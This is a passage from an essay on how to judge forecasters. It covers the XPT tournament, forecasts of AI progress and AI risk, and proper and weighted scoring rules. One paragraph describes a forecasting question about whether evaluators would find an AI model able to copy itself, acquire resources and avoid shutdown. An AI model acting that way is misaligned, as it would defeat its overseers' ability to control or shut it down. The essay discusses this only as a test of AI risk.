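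The 98% is too confident, because it leaves out the chance that the trend breaks, and the recession record shows how badly forecasters judge that chance. A sensible forecaster would go somewhat lower, but going as low as 10% would require strong evidence of a particular obstacle, such as a chip shortage. Leading forecasters may have made this kind of error when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. No machine had ever solved one, but that is a poor base rate if AI is improving quickly rather than standing still.

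## What near-term accuracy says about judgments of long-term AI risk

Nobody can score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 for decades, so people choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% often look at who has been right about nearer events. This only helps if people who are right about the next two or three years are also more likely to be right about the rest of the century. The XPT collected both short-term and long-term forecasts from the same people. Enough of its early questions have resolved to show who was more accurate, and whether the more accurate people were more worried than the rest.

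### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions looking less than three years, ten years, and thirty or more years ahead. The final list had 172 questions.

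According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Such prizes were no use for questions about 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute also tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

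Karger and colleagues report that after four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one participant recalled in the comments on the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat.

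### What had come true by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
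| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though an average of 25% means that they were surprised too. Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives

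$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65.$$

The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they weren't independent tests of the experts' view of AI progress. Anyone who underestimated that improvement on one question was likely to underestimate it on the others. Four independent results would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view by 65, but if these amount to a single surprise, they raise the odds by a factor of only 2 to 4.

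Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some of the experts' advantage on AI could come from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to suit AI in those years.

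Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities that continued as before. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend-extending one.

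### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result weakens an argument on each side. Someone who prefers 0.38% because superforecasters have better records can't use the XPT as support, since their record there was no better than the experts'. Someone who prefers 3% because the experts were less surprised by AI has to explain why accuracy across all the questions didn't correlate with concern about AI risk. The result isn't very surprising, because the two groups had nearly the same accuracy despite an eightfold difference in their estimates of AI extinction, so accuracy could hardly have explained that difference.

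It is much weaker evidence that no link exists. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The data can therefore rule out a strong link between people's scores and their beliefs about risk, but skill is another matter. A score on 38 questions is partly skill and partly luck, and the luck dilutes any correlation. Suppose that skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and that the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation that researchers would expect to see is

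$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15,$$

which is about the size of the noise. The quarter is a guess, but the overlap among the AI questions makes the effective number of tests smaller than 38, and nearly everyone gets a good score on unlikely events that don't happen.

The participants were also too similar in skill to provide a good test. The skill gap between the tournament's best and worst groups was a tenth of the gap between the median participant and the public. Adding the public would widen the range, but it would raise the problem of how to ask about tiny probabilities. The public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages, so even the direction of the correlation between near-term accuracy and estimated risk might depend on the form of the question.

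Asking more questions also wouldn't show whether accurate forecasters are right about 2100, because the institute measured only whether they hold particular opinions about it. A correlation can fail to detect even a shared opinion. If the most accurate forecasters all gave figures close to 1%, while the others were scattered evenly above and below, the correlation between accuracy and forecast would be zero.

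Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers did give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That might reflect good judgment, or it might only show that they knew what the others thought. However, a commenter on the institute's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest, including Metaculus and a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample of people who may all know each other.

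### Looking for a question that would settle it

If general accuracy can't settle the disagreement, a particular event might. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger to work together to find events that could. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

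Eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls barely narrowed the disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The format is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement this time, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

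The participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and said how each possible answer would change their estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would move them. If it didn't happen, the worried group would be reassured that AI had improved for several more years without this danger appearing. The median pair of opponents had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. Their own forecasts implied that this gap would shrink, on average, to 21.48 points once they knew the answer, so one of the best questions would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

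This figure averages over both possible answers, and an unexpected answer could move one side much further. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that we should expect small numbers. If a single near-term question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The questions that made little difference to either side's view of the risk are more relevant to the XPT. They covered progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, which are what most AI forecasting surveys ask about. Both groups already thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They disagreed about what would happen next: how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing every human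 would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Someone could therefore forecast every AI benchmark result of the 2020s correctly and still hold either view.

The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer period. For the next thousand years, and for a wider set of harms that included a great loss of population or human well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Several sceptics also said their own low figures for 2100 were alarming. One argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. That doesn't hold for every policy, because a drastic measure might be justified at 25% but not at 1%. But if a minor precaution is worth taking at a risk of 0.1%,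 both groups' medians justify it, and nobody has to decide which group forecasts better.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress still matter to anyone planning for the next few years, and they now have a fairly long record. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions about quantities. The AI questions may have been harder, but Metaculus's overall record was a poor guide to how well it would do on them.

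*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, including MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The XPT's superforecasters also underestimated progress during this period, so the two results may reflect a single mistake about language models.

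A later group of 421 people, mostly young AI professionals, did better. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, they forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

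| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
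| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best known score to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before that announcement and somewhat above it afterwards.

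Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. For example, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give useful help to people with only basic training. A biosecurity agency that had picked its advisers by their benchmark forecasts would have learned little about how well they judged this risk.

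The survey also found almost no difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly higher, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about whether high scores bring human-level AI any closer. Much the same seems to be true of the participants in the 2023 collaboration, who agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what it would do.

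### What the expert panel has got wrong so far

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Events have already overtaken several of its forecasts for distant dates.

The clearest case is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a model needed to solve just five to reach the 2030 forecast. Earlier models had already solved three of the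 15 between them. The experts clearly expected progress to be slower than it was, but their forecast would have looked much better or worse if GPT-5.2 had solved a couple fewer or more problems.

Forecasts about the length of tasks that AI can complete followed the same pattern. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

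The forecasts were further off in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. AI researchers as a whole had been even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, cited in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

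Todd sits on the panel and scored his own forecasts along with the others. He had forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts, and the best score reached 94% in September. The young professionals in the 2025 survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, has so far been one of the more accurate forecasts; events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

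Superforecasters do not always expect the slowest AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the panel's survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute found likely parity in July 2026. In October 2025, the institute had extrapolated past results in a straight line and arrived at late 2026, which was closer than any of the three medians. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, and that the two groups now give almost the same answers.

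Some of this record looks worse than it is because, in the first years of any long-running panel, underestimates come to light before overestimates. If the median forecast for 2030 is 33%, a score of 33% in 2025 shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high until 2030. Forecasts for a fixed date avoid this problem once the date has passed. The 2025 survey asked for forecasts of that kind, and its benchmark forecasts were close on average, with one too high and two clearly too low. The panel's early misses don't show that forecasts of AI should always be raised.

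### How much a short-term record should count

Short-term forecasting skill may carry over to long-term questions. The XPT's participants beat ordinary educated people by a wide margin, and superforecasters keep their advantage from year to year on many subjects. Habits such as checking base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes should be of some use over any time span. One commenter on the collaboration's results argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to want the danger to be real, because it would make them some of the most important people in history.

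Another commenter's explanation fits the same facts. Anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain in several steps how it would happen, while anyone predicting continuity can point to history. The worried side would then rely on longer arguments whether or not it was right. The superforecasters' agreement with one another also counts for less than their number suggests. In both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether a person's own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests that members influenced one another and their opinions were not fully independent.

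The XPT's algorithms are a stronger reason for caution. Extending the trend works best on slow-moving quantities, and over three years it was at least as accurate as the participants. But it is useless for the question people most want answered, the risk of extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct and the trend therefore gives a risk of zero for any date. Forecasters who did well with a similar method may be no better at estimating that risk. A record across many subjects doesn't remove this worry. A study of about a million resolved questions found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

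How much the short-term record should move anyone depends on a number that nobody knows. Take someone who is evenly split between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which averages to 1.69%. Suppose that the results on AI benchmarks convince this person completely that the experts are better at forecasting AI over a few years. Write $t$ for the chance that the better short-term group also has the better figure for 2100. The new estimate is

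$$3t + 0.38(1-t) \text{ per cent}.$$

The estimate rises to only 1.82% if $t$ is 55%, and to 2.48% if $t$ is 80%. A government with a decision threshold of 2% would change its mind only if $t$ were above about 62%, and it could not learn whether $t$ is that high from any amount of further evidence about benchmarks.

The low value seems more reasonable for extinction, because the 2023 participants said AI progress would hardly change their estimates of the risk. For questions about when AI will reach some level of ability, $t$ should be much higher, because those questions are closer to the ones forecasters have already answered. A ministry deciding when to have its safety rules ready has good reason to consult the people who were right about AI in 2025, but much less reason to adopt their figure for extinction. A poor short-term record can still help screen out people whose probabilities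 are wrong about nearly everything, but neither group in the XPT was close to that bad.

The next large set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Researchers will then be able to compare, for the first time, the same people's accuracy at two or three years with their accuracy at eight. If the people who did well by 2025 also do well on the 2030 questions, that would be a reason to raise $t$, though 2100 would still be seventy years away.

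## Why forecasters cannot be judged only on the disasters that happened

The obvious way to find people who could warn of an AI disaster is to look for those who foresaw earlier disasters, as the public does after most shocks. Economists who predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 became famous for it, and many people thought they were better forecasters than their colleagues. Forecasters who miss a disaster can be punished. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a shorter sentence for the official.

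*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that if forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happened, their best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Suppose a careful forecaster gives each of twenty separate disasters a 5% chance, and one of them happens. Judged on that one alone, she looks badly wrong, while a rival who gave all twenty a 100% chance looks right, because nobody counts the nineteen false alarms.

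### How extra weight on disasters distorts an honest 5%

A milder remedy would count every question but give the disasters more weight. Suppose an organiser multiplies the Brier penalty by $a$ when the event happens and by $b$ when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of

$$ap(1-r)^2 + b(1-p)r^2.$$

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which means $ap(1-r) = b(1-p)r$, and so

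$$r = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If disasters count ten times as much as non-disasters, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% does best by reporting $0.5/(0.5+0.95)$, or 34%. Her expected penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.45 for reporting 5%. If $b$ is zero, so that only disasters count, she does best by reporting 100% for any disaster she thinks is possible.

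Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the same formula gives the best report under any strictly proper score. The weights always multiply the odds by $a/b$. With an eightfold weight on "yes", someone who agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would do best by reporting 3%. That was the AI experts' median, so a reader could no longer tell the two views apart.

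A user can reasonably think that missing a disaster is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but that preference belongs in the decision threshold: the user should act when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. This user should not act on an honest forecast of 5%, but the inflated forecast of 34% would seem to justify acting. The user could correct for the inflation by acting only on forecasts above 50%, which is what an honest 9% becomes when inflated. But this works only if every forecaster has inflated in the same way, and some will have been honest.

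An organiser who cares most about missed disasters can use a proper score that puts most of its weight on low thresholds. The organiser can also safely give some questions more weight than others if they fix the weights in advance. An evaluator who wants to examine the alarming cases can select them by forecast instead of by outcome, which Lerch and colleagues consider unproblematic. For example, someone who looked up every time the rival said 100% would find the nineteen false alarms.

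### How an extremist wins

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and an unpredictable part, which accounted for two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and accurately stated the uncertainty from the second. Another forecaster knew only the long-run pattern, a standard bell curve centred on zero. A third, the "extremist", had the same information as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better.

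| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run pattern only | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecasts the largest outcomes best, even though it is by far the worst forecaster overall. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, but only a third of that was foreseeable, so the perfect forecaster's typical estimate was about 0.7. The extremist's typical estimate was about 3.2, which happened to be closer to 2.1.

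When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation foreseeable, the perfect forecaster also ranked first when scored only on extreme outcomes. So a record of predicting disasters is better evidence of skill in fields where good forecasters can foresee most disasters. They can't foresee most recessions or earthquakes, and they probably can't foresee most AI accidents either.

Lerch and colleagues found similarly odd results in real data when they compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model that let its estimates of volatility change over time scored best for both growth and inflation, on both the log score and the CRPS, and at both one and four quarters ahead. On the tenth or so of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with fixed volatility beat it in every comparison. On the quarters with the highest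 inflation, a model that had come last overall at one quarter ahead came first in three of four comparisons.

The restricted scores also made all four models look better at predicting high inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. That is hard to believe, since the models had more recent data for the current quarter.

Human forecasters show the same pattern. In a 2010 study that Lerch and colleagues cite, Denrell and Fang looked at the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists and found that those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. They concluded that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event is a sign of poor judgment. That seems too strong as a general rule, because in a predictable field the best forecasters would predict the extremes as well.

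### Scores that concentrate on large losses

For forecasts of quantities, there are proper ways to emphasise the extremes. One is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which applies the Brier score at every cut-off $z$, as the CRPS does, but gives some cut-offs more weight than others:

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome $y$ is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 when $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the cut-off $z$ and not on the outcome, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

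As an invented example, suppose Gina and Hugo forecast how much AI incidents will cost a country next year.

| Cost above | True chance | Gina | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| $100 million | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| $1 billion | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

With equal weight on the four cut-offs, Hugo's errors add 0.045 to his expected score and Gina's add 0.0026, so Gina wins. A regulator who cares only about costs above $1 billion could give the first two cut-offs no weight. Hugo's errors then add nothing and Gina's still add 0.0026, so Hugo wins. He has no reason to exaggerate, because even in years when little goes wrong, the score includes his probabilities for the $1 billion and $10 billion cut-offs.

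The regulator might wait a long time to discover that Hugo is better. Gina gave lower probabilities, so she gets the better weighted score in any year when costs stay below $1 billion. That is 94% of years, and there is a 54% chance of ten such years in a row. A single billion-dollar year would put Hugo ahead, even after 26 years below that level.

Another family of scores reweights the forecast itself. One of these, the conditional likelihood score, ignores years in which costs stay below $1 billion. In other years, it rescales each forecast as if the forecaster had already known that costs would pass $1 billion, then applies the log score. Hugo gave a 6% chance that costs would pass $1 billion and a 1% chance that they would pass $10 billion, so his rescaled chance of costs passing $10 billion is one in six. An alarmist who had said 60% and 10% would also get one in six, and so the same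 score on this question. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) points out that such a score disregards how likely the forecaster thought the important events were. The score is also undefined if the forecaster gave those events no chance.

The censored likelihood score fixes the first of these faults by treating all lower-cost years as one outcome and scoring the probability of that outcome too. Hugo gave it 94% and the alarmist 40%, so the alarmist is now penalised for the false alarm in ordinary years. If the evaluator records only whether costs stayed below $1 billion, fell between $1 billion and $10 billion, or went higher, Hugo's expected lead over Gina is 0.060 a year. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in his favour would take about 50 years.

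Lerch and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulations with samples of 100 outcomes. In one set, large outcomes were more common than under a bell curve. As the threshold rose, the threshold-weighted and censored scores increasingly favoured the forecast that gave large outcomes too little probability, because so few outcomes reached the threshold. The ordinary log score over all the data often detected the better forecast at least as well. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason for this. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test distinguishes them better than comparing the probabilities they gave to all the data.

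In practice, neither forecast is exactly right. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies to Lerch and colleagues that weighted scores are useful when a forecast is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere, as Hugo's is. Allen accepts that weighted scores may be less powerful in general, but argues that any difference they find is easier to interpret. For AI incidents, a weighted score would at least measure what the regulator wants to know. It would work much better for incidents costing $10 million than for those costing $10 billion.

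All these scores require a full set of probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since proposed one. It also covers every case, not only the extreme ones.

### A contest that "no change" won

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have tried a different remedy. The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS) publishes monthly forecasts of political violence around the world. Such systems are good at predicting that violence will continue where it is already common, but they tend to miss sudden changes. In 2020 the ViEWS team therefore held a competition to forecast changes in monthly conflict deaths in Africa. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022), 15 teams took part. They forecast the change in the logarithm of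 one plus the number of deaths, so a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counted about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700.

Squared error was the main measure, but it could favour models that predicted no change anywhere, especially for small areas. To reward teams for predicting real changes, the organisers added a measure called Targeted Absolute Distance with Direction Augmentation (TADDA).

TADDA starts with the gap between forecast and outcome. It adds a penalty if the two lie on opposite sides of a neutral zone, which runs from −0.048 to +0.048 and covers changes of about 5% or less. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the near edge of the zone. If a team forecasts a rise of 0.50 and violence falls by 0.30, the gap is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.452, for a total of about 1.25. A forecast of zero would have scored 0.30 and can never incur the penalty.

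In the country-level contest, forecasting zero everywhere got a better TADDA score than any team's entry. The independent scoring committee decided that a measure favouring near-constant forecasts was a poor choice, and judged accuracy by squared error.

Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, worked out which predictions get the best expected TADDA score. A forecaster who is less than 50% sure of the direction of change should submit a number inside the neutral zone, and one who is only slightly surer should submit a number exactly on its edge. Even a confident forecaster should usually submit a smaller change than she expects.

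In one example, the forecaster is 62% sure of a rise beyond the neutral zone, and on average she expects a change of 0.167, or roughly 18% more deaths. The submission with the best expected TADDA score is 0.060, or about 6% more deaths. Submitting the average she actually expects has an expected score of 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.216 for submitting zero. Without the direction penalty, submitting that average would have an expected score of 0.195, better than the 0.216 for zero.

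Bracher and colleagues tested this on the competition's country data for 2017 to 2019. They built a simple model from each country's last nine months of deaths and used it to make two sets of forecasts. One set reported the model's average, and the other reported the number expected to score best under TADDA.

| Forecast | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, average | 0.575 | 0.382 |
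| Simple model, tuned to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| ViEWS combined forecast | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The forecasts in the first two rows reflect the same beliefs, yet one scores worse than "no change" on TADDA and the other scores better. The direction penalty favoured "no change", but so did the fact that 72% of the actual changes were zero. The organisers had introduced TADDA to reward predictions of change, but it instead encouraged forecasters to play changes down, the opposite of the exaggeration that extra weight on disasters encourages. Many teams had also built their models to minimise squared error rather than TADDA.

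Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring the size of the change with an ordinary measure and the stated probability of an increase with the Brier score. Another option is to ask for full probability distributions, as ViEWS did in its next challenge. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, explain that a single number can hide the risk that matters most. To adapt their example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but a relief agency would prepare for them differently. The new challenge scores these distributions in three ways, including the CRPS and a version of the log score, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) notes that researchers have still not agreed on how to measure escalation.

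### The plea of the right mistake

Forecasters with poor records sometimes say that their errors were the prudent ones. Tetlock examined this defence in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he collected predictions over two decades. He studied 284 experts (*Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*), all of whom commented or advised on politics or economics for a living. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes how they rated the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who explained the world through one big idea, made more extreme and less accurate forecasts than "foxes", who drew on many smaller ideas.

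Many of the experts disputed their scores. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. Others said their predictions had nearly come true, though almost none of them made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had failed. To test the first defense, Tetlock used "value adjustments" that rescored the forecasts, penalizing experts less for the kind of error they considered less serious. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that none of these adjustments closed the hedgehogs' gap with the foxes.

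The hedgehogs came second even though this test was generous to them. Penalizing false alarms less is much the same as giving extra weight to the disasters that happened, which can put an exaggerator ahead of a better forecaster. Because Tetlock adjusted the scores afterwards, the experts could not have changed their forecasts to exploit the leniency, but they would have had a reason to if he had promised it in advance.

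The result is about hedgehogs as a group, and a particular expert may still have chosen the less harmful mistake. To find out, we can ask experts in advance for an honest probability and for how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Someone who says that an AI accident has a 5% chance, and that missing it would be fifty times as bad as a false alarm, is recommending action at any probability above about 2%. That remains good advice if no accident happens, and the 5% can go into the forecaster's record unadjusted.

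## When weighting questions by importance keeps honest answers best

Tetlock's experts asked for leniency after they had seen the results. An organiser who thinks some questions matter more than others can say so beforehand, by giving each question an importance weight that sets how much it counts towards a forecaster's total. If question $i$ has weight $w_i$, forecast $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, and $S$ is a proper score such as the Brier score, the importance-weighted total is

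$$\sum_i w_i\,S(p_i,y_i).$$

Lower is still better. Dividing by the sum of all the weights turns the total into an average and changes nothing else.

Weights can correct the imbalance between the gym visit and the dangerous flaw. Under the Brier score, the better forecaster's expected advantage was 25 times as large on the gym question as on the flaw question. If the flaw question has 100 times the weight, her advantage on it becomes four times as large as on the gym question.

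### Why fixed weights are safe

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a yes on question $i$ is $q_i$. If the weights are known numbers, her expected total is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[S(p_i,y_i)].$$

Each forecast $p_i$ appears in only one term of this sum. Because $S$ is proper, the expected score on question $i$ is smallest when $p_i=q_i$, and multiplying it by a positive weight $w_i$ doesn't change that. She therefore minimises the sum by answering every question honestly. Under the Brier score, any other set of answers adds $\sum_i w_i(p_i-q_i)^2$ to her expected total.

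The proof doesn't require the questions to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the outcomes are related. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give a more general version in which each question can have its own proper score. A weight of zero gives forecasters no reason to either lie or be honest on that question, and a negative weight would reward errors.

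The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected total score. A prize for first place can give them a different aim, which the next section covers.

### A weight that depends on another event

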